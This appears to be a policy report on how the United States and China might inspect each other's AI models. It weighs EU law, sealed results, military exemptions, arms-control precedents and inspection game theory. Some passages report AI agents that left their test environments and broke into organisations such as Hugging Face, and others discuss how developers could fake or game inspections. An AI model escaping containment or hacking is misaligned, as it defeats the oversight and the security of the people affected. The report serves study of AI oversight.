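Lawyers also doubt that an escape can bring a model within the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation that centres on when a product enters the market or service. An agent that breaks into a company is hard to describe as a product supplied to it. The Commission could invoke the exception for real-world testing, but the Act defines this as temporary testing to gather data, which seems to mean testing that a developer carries out deliberately. The sceptics' reading seems stronger,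 though no court has decided the question.

Even if the official is right, the Commission would gain its power only after a model had escaped. If a model never escapes, officials may have to wait for its European launch. Some of the most advanced models might launch in the EU a few weeks later than elsewhere, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Act's text therefore doesn't support the press claim of a general power to evaluate models before release. Two rival states that wanted such a power would have to write it into their agreement and specify when it begins.

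### Notice without access

The two states could instead tell each other about unreleased models without giving access to them. California's law on frontier AI already requires something similar of large developers, which must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying test data and are not independently checked. The law also applies to models that a company uses "extensively", but it doesn't define the word.

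*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes fuller reports on a model's capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. A developer would be reluctant to send all of that to a rival, since an account of how staff use the model could show which parts of its research the developer has automated. Rivals might instead tell each other only that a model above an agreed level of hacking ability has entered internal use, but the other side's spies would still learn that there was something new to steal.

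Notices also depend on developers sending them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software-sharing service. A rival government can't fine OpenAI, so it should expect less reliable notices than the Commission gets.

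### Sealed results and supplied questions

A developer could also test its model before release and keep the result secret until afterwards, in a way that prevents it from changing the result in the meantime. It would put the result *r* and a long random number *s* in a file and send the rival only

*c* = *H*(*r*, *s*),

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The rival can't feasibly recover the result from the fingerprint, and the developer can't feasibly find a different result that matches it. At release the developer hands over *r* and *s*, and the rival repeats the calculation. Without the random number, the rival could calculate the fingerprint of every possible score and see which one matched.

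The seal stops the developer from changing its reported result later, but the result could still be false, so inspectors would have to rerun the test after release. If the sealed file recorded one successful attack in ten attempts and the released model succeeded in eight, the developer might have lied, or it might have improved the model in between. To let inspectors find out which, the file should also contain a fingerprint of the tested weights, and the developer should keep that version for them to test.

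Even a sealed result reveals that there is a model to test. The states could avoid this by exchanging a fingerprint every month, whether or not they had anything new, because an empty file's fingerprint would look like any other. They would also need to set a date for opening the files, perhaps six months after the test. Otherwise, a developer could keep a result sealed forever by never releasing the model. Until the files are opened, a sealed result would not warn the rival or prevent an accident.

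If the developer chose the test, it could pick an easy one. The inspectors could instead supply the questions and let the developer run them on its own machines. The developer would see which attacks the inspectors know about, but the inspectors would not get direct access to the model. A short deadline would make it harder for the developer to train the model on the questions or have staff write the answers.

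Whatever the deadline, a developer could falsely report that its model had failed a test. Washington would probably believe a Chinese report that a model had passed a hacking test, but doubt a report that it had failed. Sealing the full record of the test would help if inspectors could later ask the stored version the same questions. A developer that had lied would then risk exposure within months. That risk might deter a company that needs foreign customers, but it would do much less to deter an intelligence service with its own model.

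## Would military and classified systems be left out?

An inspection agreement between the United States and China would almost certainly leave out military and classified AI systems. The EU's AI Act and the first binding international treaty on AI both leave them out. But armies often use versions of the same commercial models that inspectors would want to see, so how much inspectors could see would depend heavily on whether an exemption covers only one use of a model or the model itself.

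### What existing law excludes

Paragraph 3 of *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a defence ministry or a private contractor. It also exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. This would include an American system that runs in Virginia and writes intelligence reports for a base in Germany.

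Because of the word "exclusively", a developer can't put its chatbot beyond the European Commission's reach by also selling it to an army. According to *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains subject to the Act. If an army adopts a civilian system, only the army's use is exempt. The Commission's public guide describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, but under the Act it depends on how a system is marketed or used.

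The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, whereas the Act's exclusions for research mention both systems and models. A lawyer could argue that the Act still covers a general-purpose model sold only to armies. The Commission would probably not try this, since the same article leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It is also hard in practice to separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out.

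The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely from its framework convention on AI (2024). For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention but may choose to, and its national security activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), dual-use systems remain covered as far as they serve other purposes. The convention also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a model in training would usually not be covered, whoever the customer was.

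The convention has had little practical effect so far. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect and that only the EU had ratified it by September 2026. The United States had signed it, and China took no part in the negotiations. An EU text published by EU Monitor says the AI Act will be the main law implementing the convention within the EU and notes that both exclude national security.

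Governments insisted on the exemptions even though neither instrument would have given a rival state's inspectors access to military models. They would have much stronger reasons to insist on them in an agreement that gave inspectors that access.

### Two statements on human control

The United States and China have made two statements about military AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must stay in charge of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Biden's national security adviser telling reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

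Bessent described the second pledge on 20 November 2026, after the Shenzhen meeting. It is broader, but its scope is unclear. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. Under the first wording, a person would have to approve each target that an AI system selected, while under the second, a person might approve the start of an operation and leave the targets to the software.

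The Chinese wording is even vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which refers to AI in general. The 2026 pledge covers far more than the 2024 statement, which concerns a single decision. But the pledge rests on one American official's account of a conversation, whereas both governments put the 2024 statement in writing.

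Neither statement provides for any check. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two sides have not explained how the newer pledge would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. This would not formally break the pledge, because a human would still be involved.

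Even full access to the models wouldn't show whether humans control their use. The weights of a targeting model are the same whether an officer has to approve each strike or the software fires by itself. Inspectors would have to look at command procedures, control software and records of past decisions, which armies guard at least as closely as their models, and a commander could change the procedures as soon as the inspectors left. Testing the model could answer narrower questions, such as whether it obeys an order to stop or tries to get around an approval step. Excluding military models therefore matters less for a promise about human control than for a promise about what models can do.

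### Commercial models in military use

The American military gets much of its most advanced AI from the companies whose models an agreement would cover. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. That June Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a month after a similar award to OpenAI. In December the Pentagon opened an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

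The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms for using Claude later in February, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

Chinese forces appear to rely on commercial models as well, though the evidence is thinner because much of it comes from purchasing notices, patents and research papers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's technology and can carry out support tasks by itself. Reuters could not establish whether all the products described in the documents had been built.

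An exemption for "military AI" could therefore cover very different things:

| What the military holds | What civilian inspections would still show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of an inspected model | The model's underlying abilities, if inspectors can test it without safeguards | The data, tools and permissions that the military gives it |
| A version trained further on secret data | The starting point, and a rough idea of what more training could add | New skills and changed refusals |
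| A separate model | Nothing directly | Nearly everything |

A military model that is an exact copy of a civilian one is the least troubling case. If the civilian version gets through the imitation network with its safeguards off, the military copy can almost certainly do so too. Agent software built by military hackers might let the copy do better, so the civilian result is a lower bound on what the copy can do.

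If a classified system is a version of the civilian model trained on secret data, inspectors could estimate its abilities by fine-tuning the civilian model on public material about the same subject and measuring how much it improved. This method would require at least grey-box access, and the estimate would be poor if the secret data included thousands of records of real break-ins. A separate model would escape inspection entirely, and a state that expected strict inspections would have a reason to build one.

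Equal exemptions would also hide more about American military systems than Chinese ones. When Chinese forces build on DeepSeek's published weights, American testers can download the same weights without any agreement, but Chinese testers cannot obtain the closed models behind Claude Gov. Beijing could reasonably ask for deeper access to the civilian versions of those models in return for exempting the military ones.

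### How nuclear safeguards handle military material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires states without nuclear weapons to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to bombs. The treaty does not forbid other military uses, and some states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered submarines.

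Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard agreement for these states, a state that wants to withdraw material for a "non-proscribed military activity" must first tell the agency. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons and that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material only peacefully. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections stop. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

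Paragraph 14 thus suspends inspections but leaves the promise in force. A submarine's fuel may go uninspected for years, but turning it into a bomb is still illegal. The AI Act's exclusion goes further because it exempts exclusively military systems from the rules themselves. Two rival states could choose the nuclear model. A ban on releasing self-spreading attack software, for example, would then bind their armed forces even though no inspector could visit them. Each side would have to rely on its spies to detect a violation, but it could still object that the other had broken the agreement.

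No state is publicly known to have completed such a withdrawal, although Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have raised the matter with the agency. Critics call the paragraph a loophole because the fuel for one submarine can contain enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no duty to accept inspections, but all of them, including the United States and China, have volunteered some civilian sites. The American offer dates from 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson said the agency could inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". He wanted to address fears in countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Under these voluntary arrangements, the state lists the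 eligible sites, the agency selects some of them, and the state may later withdraw material or remove a site. China's agreement took effect in 1989, and the agency has since inspected sites including a Chinese enrichment plant.

These inspections can confirm only that material at the selected sites stayed in peaceful use or left under the agreed rules. They show nothing about American or Chinese warheads. But they have given inspectors practice in large, modern plants and have shielded the nuclear powers from the charge that they impose burdens on others that their own companies escape. A voluntary list of civilian AI models could achieve about as much, and either government could offer one without discussing its armed forces.

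### Counting chips instead of weights

Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied. If a state moves a kilogram of uranium from a power station to a submarine, inspectors can subtract it from the total. An army that takes a copy of a model's weights leaves the original available for inspectors to test, but reporting the number of copies taken is useless because one exempt copy can become a thousand overnight.

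Computing time behaves more like uranium, because a chip that is training a secret model can't serve customers at the same moment. Let *T* be the total chip-hours available at the declared data centres in some period, and *I* the chip-hours that inspectors have matched to work they can examine. The exempt work *X* at those sites can then be no larger than the remainder:

*X* ≤ *T* − *I*.

In an invented example, a site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 195 million of them, at most 21 million went to military work. If training a new leading model takes 100 million chip-hours, the military can't have trained one there in that time, though it could have fine-tuned an existing model. But it could have spread the training over five such periods, so inspectors would have to keep a running total. They would not learn what the exempt work was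 for, just as the IAEA learns nothing about the submarine.

This depends on the inspectors knowing where the data centres are, so a secret military site would defeat it. The inspected state would also reveal roughly how much computing its armed forces use, and it may consider even that figure secret.

### Whether the rest is worth having

An agreement that excludes military systems is arguably worth little, because states fear one another's armies and intelligence services much more than their chatbots. An agreement about hacking would exempt the organisations most likely to break into a rival's power grid on purpose. Each government could also move its most dangerous work into the exempt category, and strict civilian inspections would encourage it to do so.

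The case for an agreement is that the largest training programmes appear, for now, to be commercial. The Pentagon buys models from companies that train them mainly for other customers, so inspecting those companies would cover the source of much of what American forces use. The same seems to be true of DeepSeek and the Chinese military. This argument would weaken if either government started a large training programme of its own, so an agreement would have to limit exempt computing from the start.

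Commercial laboratories can also cause serious harm by accident. For example, a military exemption would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If the two governments mainly want to prevent such accidents, an agreement that exempts their armed forces could still achieve most of that aim, but it would give them very little protection from deliberate attack.

The claim that inspections build useful habits is harder to assess. IAEA inspectors gained experience at civilian sites, but after decades of visits they still have no access to the American or Chinese weapons programmes. An AI agreement that began with civilian models might also stay limited to them for decades. Its drafters should therefore judge it by what civilian inspections achieve. They should also write the exemption as narrowly as the AI Act does, so that a model with any civilian users remains open to inspection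 no matter who else has a copy.

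## How did unequal parties share inspections under the INF and Open Skies treaties?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 each let Washington and Moscow carry out the same number of inspections a year, and required them to accept the same number, although the two had very different things to inspect. Both sides accepted equal quotas largely because the treaties limited what inspectors could see. An inspector at a missile base could count the missiles but learned very little about how to build one. It is much harder to learn what AI models a rival has without also learning how to build them.

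### Unequal arsenals, equal quotas

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, records that the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles for destruction and the United States 846. The Soviet missiles and their support facilities were spread over 130 sites, and the American ones over 31.

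The United States had been asking for on-site inspections in arms-control talks for more than 30 years. In the autumn of 1986, around the time of the Reykjavik summit, Moscow agreed in principle to intrusive inspections, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

Under the INF treaty, the number of some inspections depended on the size of each side's arsenal. Each side could visit the other's listed sites at the start to check the declared numbers, and again when a site closed. In the first 60 days, the Americans carried out 114 of the initial inspections and the Soviets 31. Both sides had the same rights, but the Soviet Union accepted far more visits because it had more sites.

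Short-notice inspections had a fixed quota. Article XI, in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), allows each side 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, which adds up to

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185.

Each side used all 60 of its inspections in the first three years. The equal quota burdened the Americans more because they had fewer sites. If inspectors had spread their visits evenly, they would have visited each American site about every year and a half and each Soviet site about every six and a half years. The real intervals were somewhat different because the quota didn't cover factories or the sites where the two sides destroyed missiles. The imbalance was tolerable because the main effect of a visit was a day of disruption for the host.

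### What inspectors could measure

The inspecting side gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after its team had landed. The host then had nine hours to take up to ten inspectors there, and they had 24 hours to inspect it. The host could agree to as many as eight more hours, but no team needed the extra time in the first three years. Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the American inspectors, still warned that this was not "an anytime/anywhere regime".

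The inspectors brought tape measures, scales, torches and compasses. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, they could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned missile or other listed item. They could view and measure a banned missile only from the outside. If something puzzled them, they could ask their escorts to photograph it with the inspectors' own instant camera, and each side kept a print.

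The SS-25, a longer-range Soviet missile that the treaty allowed, was harder to check because it travelled in a sealed canister that could have hidden a banned SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the canister wall. The missile passed if the reading was within 50 per cent of an earlier measurement from a real SS-25. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the host to open.

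The Americans learned from this test how many warheads a missile carried but little about their design. They didn't need to know more, because the treaty let both sides keep their warheads and adapt them for other weapons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

### Two factory gates

Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what left, but they couldn't go in.

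American inspectors monitored the gate of a plant in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, where the Soviets were still assembling SS-25s. They did so because the first stage of an SS-25 looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The United States had no comparable factory, but for reciprocity it let Soviet inspectors monitor the gate of a plant in Magna, Utah, that had once made motors for the Pershing II, which was also banned. The Soviets spent years checking the larger vehicles that left the plant, but this access was probably worth much less to them than access to Votkinsk was to the Americans.

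At Votkinsk, the Americans could look inside eight canisters a year and X-ray the others. The X-ray images had to be precise enough to distinguish the second stage of an SS-20, which was 2.87 metres long, from that of an SS-25, which was 3.07 metres long. The Soviet Union had the right to install a similar X-ray machine at Magna but chose not to.

The X-ray machine caused a serious dispute in March 1990. Soviet officials had raised concerns about its safety, how the Americans would store the images and how the two sides would operate it together. They refused to let the Americans scan a missile that left the factory on 1 March, and it sat in the American compound for more than a week. On 9 March they opened its canister for the Americans to look inside, then took the missile away and sent out two more without scans. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Officials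 from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on changes, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

The Soviet objections may have been sincere, but they concerned the only machine at the gate that could see inside a modern missile the Soviets were allowed to build. Simpler tools, such as tape measures, don't seem to have caused a similar dispute. Even a state that has accepted equal inspection rights may resist when an inspection comes close to revealing its designs.

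### Equal overflight in 1955

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a different kind of equal inspection. Under his plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this as a scheme for spying.

He had a point, because Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from its maps, newspapers and technical journals, while the Soviet Union kept accurate maps secret and closed whole cities to foreigners. The first American flights might therefore have revealed bomber bases that American officials had never seen, while the first Soviet flights would mostly have confirmed what was already in print. The Soviet Union would also have lost the secrecy that later let Khrushchev exaggerate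 his missile force. A year after the summit, American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

With AI models, the positions are partly reversed, because China's leading developers are generally more open than America's. If Beijing offered to open every model on both sides to inspection, it would give up relatively little that Americans can't already download, and Washington might react much as Khrushchev did.

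### Forty-two flights each

President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in 1989. Moscow had become more open under Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). Satellites had also been photographing both countries for decades, so observation flights would reveal fewer secrets.

The Open Skies Treaty gave each member a passive quota, the number of observation flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could carry out. The active quota could not exceed the passive one, so a state that wanted to observe others had to accept flights over its own territory. Any two members also had the right to equal numbers of flights over each other.

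The quotas depended loosely on territory, as these examples from the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* show:

| Party | Passive quota, flights a year | Longest permitted flight, depending on the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 3,000 to 4,900 km |
| Russia and Belarus together | 42 | 5,000 to 6,500 km |
| Canada | 12 | 5,000 to 6,000 km |
| Germany | 12 | 1,200 km |
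| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together | 6 | 945 km |
| Portugal | 2 | 1,030 to 1,700 km |

Canada is larger than the United States but had the same quota as Germany. The distance limits partly made up for this, since one flight over Canada could cover several times as much ground as one over Germany.

Equal quotas under the Open Skies Treaty did not lead to equal numbers of flights. In the first distribution, the United States got the right to make eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which got four over the United States. No other member got any flights over American territory. Across all members, the exchange was nearly balanced for Russia and Belarus, which had to accept 28 flights and could carry out 26, most of them over Europe and Canada.

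According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on Open Skies*, the treaty let flights cover any point in a country, including airspace closed as dangerous, but limited what the aircraft could record. Cameras could not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart, which gave roughly enough detail to tell a tank from a truck. The limit was 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. The sensors had to be commercially available to all members. The observed state received at least 72 hours' notice, which gave it time to move or cover anything sensitive. It also put its own people on board and could insist on supplying the aircraft.

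An AI agreement modeled on Open Skies would include military models, which are usually exempted entirely, but would let inspectors ask only a few shallow questions about each. Armed forces would probably object even to this limited access.

Small states got more from the Open Skies Treaty than their quotas suggest. The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) explains that members could request copies of the images from anyone's flights. Portugal, for example, could study American photographs of Russian bases. Members could also form groups and redistribute their active quotas within them. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg shared one quota, and Italy and Turkey shared a flight over Ukraine. A state could transfer its flights to another member if the country being overflown agreed. But no member could use more than half of its active quota over a single state.

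### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but its inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. Russia Matters recounts that American officials later accused Russia of developing, testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. By then, neither side had the right to send inspectors to check these claims.

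Both governments had also begun to doubt that the treaty was in their interest. It did not bind China, which had built up a large force of missiles in the range it covered. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the treaty ended that August.

The Open Skies Treaty broke down over how its members carried out the flights. The United States complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along part of the Georgian border. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border with a non-member state. Russia applied this rule to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states but most governments do not. American officials also suspected Russia of using its flights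 to identify civilian infrastructure as targets. Russia rejected the accusations and complained about American restrictions.

The unequal benefits made it easier for the United States to leave, because it had excellent satellites and could do without the flights. Most European members had no reconnaissance satellites, and two German researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2020) warned that an American withdrawal would deprive them of important intelligence. The United States left anyway on 22 November 2020. Russia followed on 18 December 2021, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* (1992).

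Before Russia left the Open Skies treaty, it wanted the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to the United States. Sharing images had helped small states, but now it might let the United States see Russian bases without accepting Russian flights. A state that opened an AI model to several countries would have a similar worry, which would be much greater if inspectors took away transcripts rather than scores.

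### What an AI quota would count

The parties to the INF and Open Skies treaties could measure access by counting visits and flights because both sides knew roughly how useful each one was. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to choose a unit for measuring access.

| Possible unit | Closest treaty equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A listed missile site | Models change often, and one can exist in many versions |
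| A test day | A 24-hour visit | The value of a day depends on how many copies inspectors can run |
| A query budget | A maximum flight distance | Inspectors could spend the budget on copying the model |
| An agreed question | A neutron reading | Both sides must trust the test and its score |

A count of AI models would be hard to keep accurate, though counting seems the simplest method. The INF negotiators listed every site and updated the list every six months, but their arsenals could only shrink. AI developers keep adding models, and a company might replace its best one before the next update. It could also present a slightly altered copy as a new model to use up the inspectors' quota. Under the INF treaty, neither side could use more than half of its yearly short-notice inspections in any one country that hosted the other's missiles. This rule would transfer well, since a similar limit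 for each developer would partly answer the complaint that inspectors were singling out one company.

A test day is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much testing takes place. Inspectors who can run 1,000 copies of a model at once could do more in a day than inspectors with one copy could do in two years. The agreement would have to set the computing power as well as the time.

A query budget deals with this by limiting how much text goes into and out of the model. But realistic hacking tests need a lot of text. Suppose ten attempts on the imitation network use 50 million tokens each, or 500 million in total. With the same budget, inspectors could collect 250,000 ordinary questions and answers of 2,000 tokens each, and their country's developers could train a model on them. A budget would therefore need rules on what inspectors may ask and which outputs they may keep.

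The last option is to count answers to agreed questions. Suppose the inspecting side learns only how many of 100 attempts succeeded. There are 101 possible results, so the score carries at most

log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits

of information. Full transcripts of the same attempts could run to millions of words. Reporting only the score comes closest to the neutron test, which let inspectors distinguish one warhead from three without opening the missile. But inspectors would still need some way to know that they had tested the right model and that nobody had tampered with the score. The more closely they watched, the more they would learn.

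A workable quota would probably combine several kinds of limit, as both treaties did. The INF Treaty limited the number of visits, their length and the size of inspection teams, and Open Skies limited the number of flights, their distance and the resolution of the images.

### When one inspection reveals more than ten

Even with a well-chosen unit, two states with equal quotas would not lose equally from inspections. A missile count was useful to the side that received it whether or not that side's engineers were ahead, but a training technique is useful only to a state that doesn't already know it.

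Suppose a leading state knows 100 useful techniques and a trailing state knows 80, of which 75 are the same. The trailing state could learn 25 techniques from the leader, while the leader could learn only five in return. If a deep inspection reveals each technique with a probability of one in five, the trailing state learns on average

25 × 0.2 = 5

techniques from a single inspection. After ten inspections of the trailing state's models, the leader has learned on average

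5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 4.5.

With these invented numbers, one inspection of the leader's model reveals more than ten inspections of the trailing state's model do. The calculation treats each inspection as a fresh chance to spot the same techniques, but the leader can never learn more than five, however many inspections it carries out.

The imbalance would be much smaller if inspectors saw only scores, because a score rarely reveals a technique. It would also matter less if the leader mainly wanted to know whether the other side's models were dangerous, since it could still learn that from every new model. An equal quota therefore suits shallow tests far better than white-box inspections.

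For deeper access, the leader could ask for several inspections in return for each one it accepts, though that brings back the problem of an openly unequal text. Another option is a deal like the one that covered Magna, where Moscow monitored a gate and learned little, while Washington learned a good deal from the gate it monitored in return. On paper, the two rights were almost identical. The United States might offer China the same number of test days but give access only to an older model. Beijing would quickly notice the difference, so it would probably want something else in return.

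## How much access does game theory say a state should concede?

Game theory suggests that a state should grant the depth of access that deters cheating with the least expected harm from leaks, provided the agreement is worth more than that harm. This is often shallower than the deepest access available. The theory also explains how a deal can fail even when both governments want it, because any inspection deep enough to catch cheating may reveal too much. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the worked examples below use invented numbers.

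### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that might break a rule. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research organisation RAND Corporation, developed an early one for arms control in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). His inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Researchers have since applied similar models to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

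In the simplest inspection game, the inspected state chooses whether to cheat and the inspecting state chooses whether to inspect, and neither knows what the other has chosen. The inspecting state wouldn't inspect if it were sure the other was honest, but the other would cheat if it were sure there would be no inspection. Either side could exploit a predictable opponent, so the inspecting state has to inspect at random and decide how often to do it.

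Suppose two states have promised not to build a model that can break into computer networks unaided. A state that secretly builds one gains *g* if it gets away with it and loses *b* if inspectors catch it. Inspections take place with probability *q* in each period, say a month, and an inspection of depth *d* detects cheating with probability *p*(*d*). If keeping the promise counts as zero, the expected payoff from cheating is

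(1 − *q* × *p*(*d*)) × *g* − *q* × *p*(*d*) × *b*.

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means that

*q* × *p*(*d*) ≥ *g* / (*g* + *b*).

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a more general formula that reduces to the same threshold when an inspection always catches a cheat. The right-hand side depends only on what is at stake. Inspectors can reach the threshold with frequent shallow inspections or with rarer deep ones, and the inspected state may care a great deal which they use.

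### A worked case

Let *g* be 3 and *b* be 7, so that the threshold is 0.3.

| Access depth | Chance that an inspection detects cheating | Required chance of an inspection per period | Leak cost per inspection | Expected leak cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.2 | None is high enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Grey-box | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| White-box | 0.9 | 1/3 | 6 | 2.0 |

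Even one black-box inspection every period would catch a cheat only a fifth of the time, so black-box access would never deter cheating. Grey-box and white-box access would both deter it. A state that values the deal at 1.5 per period, before counting leaks, would accept grey-box access and refuse white-box access. A leading state has more technique to lose. If its losses from leaks were twice as high, it would expect to lose 2.4 from grey-box inspections and 4.0 from white-box ones, and would refuse both.

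To compare depths more generally, write *L*(*d*) for the leak cost of one inspection and *t* for the threshold. Inspectors need to come with probability *t* / *p*(*d*), so the expected leak cost per period is

*t* × *L*(*d*) / *p*(*d*).

The depth of access that deters with the least harm from leaks is therefore the one with the lowest ratio of leak harm to detection. That ratio is 4 for grey-box access and about 6.7 for white-box access. White-box access would have the lower ratio if secure rooms and bans on copying cut its leak harm from 6 to less than 3.6. The inspected state would then do better to allow deeper but less frequent inspections.

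A heavier penalty can also make up for weaker inspections. If *b* rose from 7 to 17, the threshold would fall to 0.15. Grey-box inspections would then need to take place in only three periods out of ten, and the leading state's expected loss from leaks would fall to 1.2, so it would accept. Black-box inspections would also deter if they took place in three periods out of four.

But the penalty deters only if the rival expects to suffer it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a partisan view, but the expected penalty does matter in the model. If the rival expected a penalty of only 3, the threshold would rise to 0.5. Grey-box inspections would then have to take place in every period, and even a state with ordinary leak costs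 would lose 2.0 from them, more than the deal is worth to it. Between the United States and China, the most likely penalty is the end of the agreement, which wouldn't deter a government that had already decided to leave.

### Using up a quota

The worked case treats every period alike, but treaties such as INF gave each side a fixed number of inspections. The inspected state can count how many are left and wait.

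Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, which always catches a cheat. The inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the rival complies throughout, and the rival gets the opposite. The inspector's payoffs then depend on what both sides do in the first period:

| | Rival complies at first | Rival cheats at once |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector uses its inspection | −1, because the rival can safely cheat in the second period | +1 |
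| Inspector waits | 0, because the remaining inspection deters cheating in the second period | −1 |

If the inspector uses its inspection in the first period with probability *x*, its expected payoff is −*x* when the rival complies at first and 2*x* − 1 when the rival cheats at once. The inspector does best to make these two payoffs equal, so that the rival can't gain by choosing when to cheat. This gives *x* = 1/3 and an expected payoff of −1/3. The inspector waits two times out of three because an inspection it hasn't used can still deter cheating later.

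The rival's best strategy is also to cheat in the first period with probability 1/3. Over the two periods it cheats in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches it in only one of the nine.

The problem gets worse as the same quota covers more periods. With these payoffs and one intended violation, von Stengel's solution for a single inspection in *n* periods is

−(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

For one inspection in 12 months, that is about −0.85, not much better than the −1 the inspector would get with no inspections. With six inspections, his formula gives about −0.18. An annual visit would therefore do little to discourage a state tempted to cheat.

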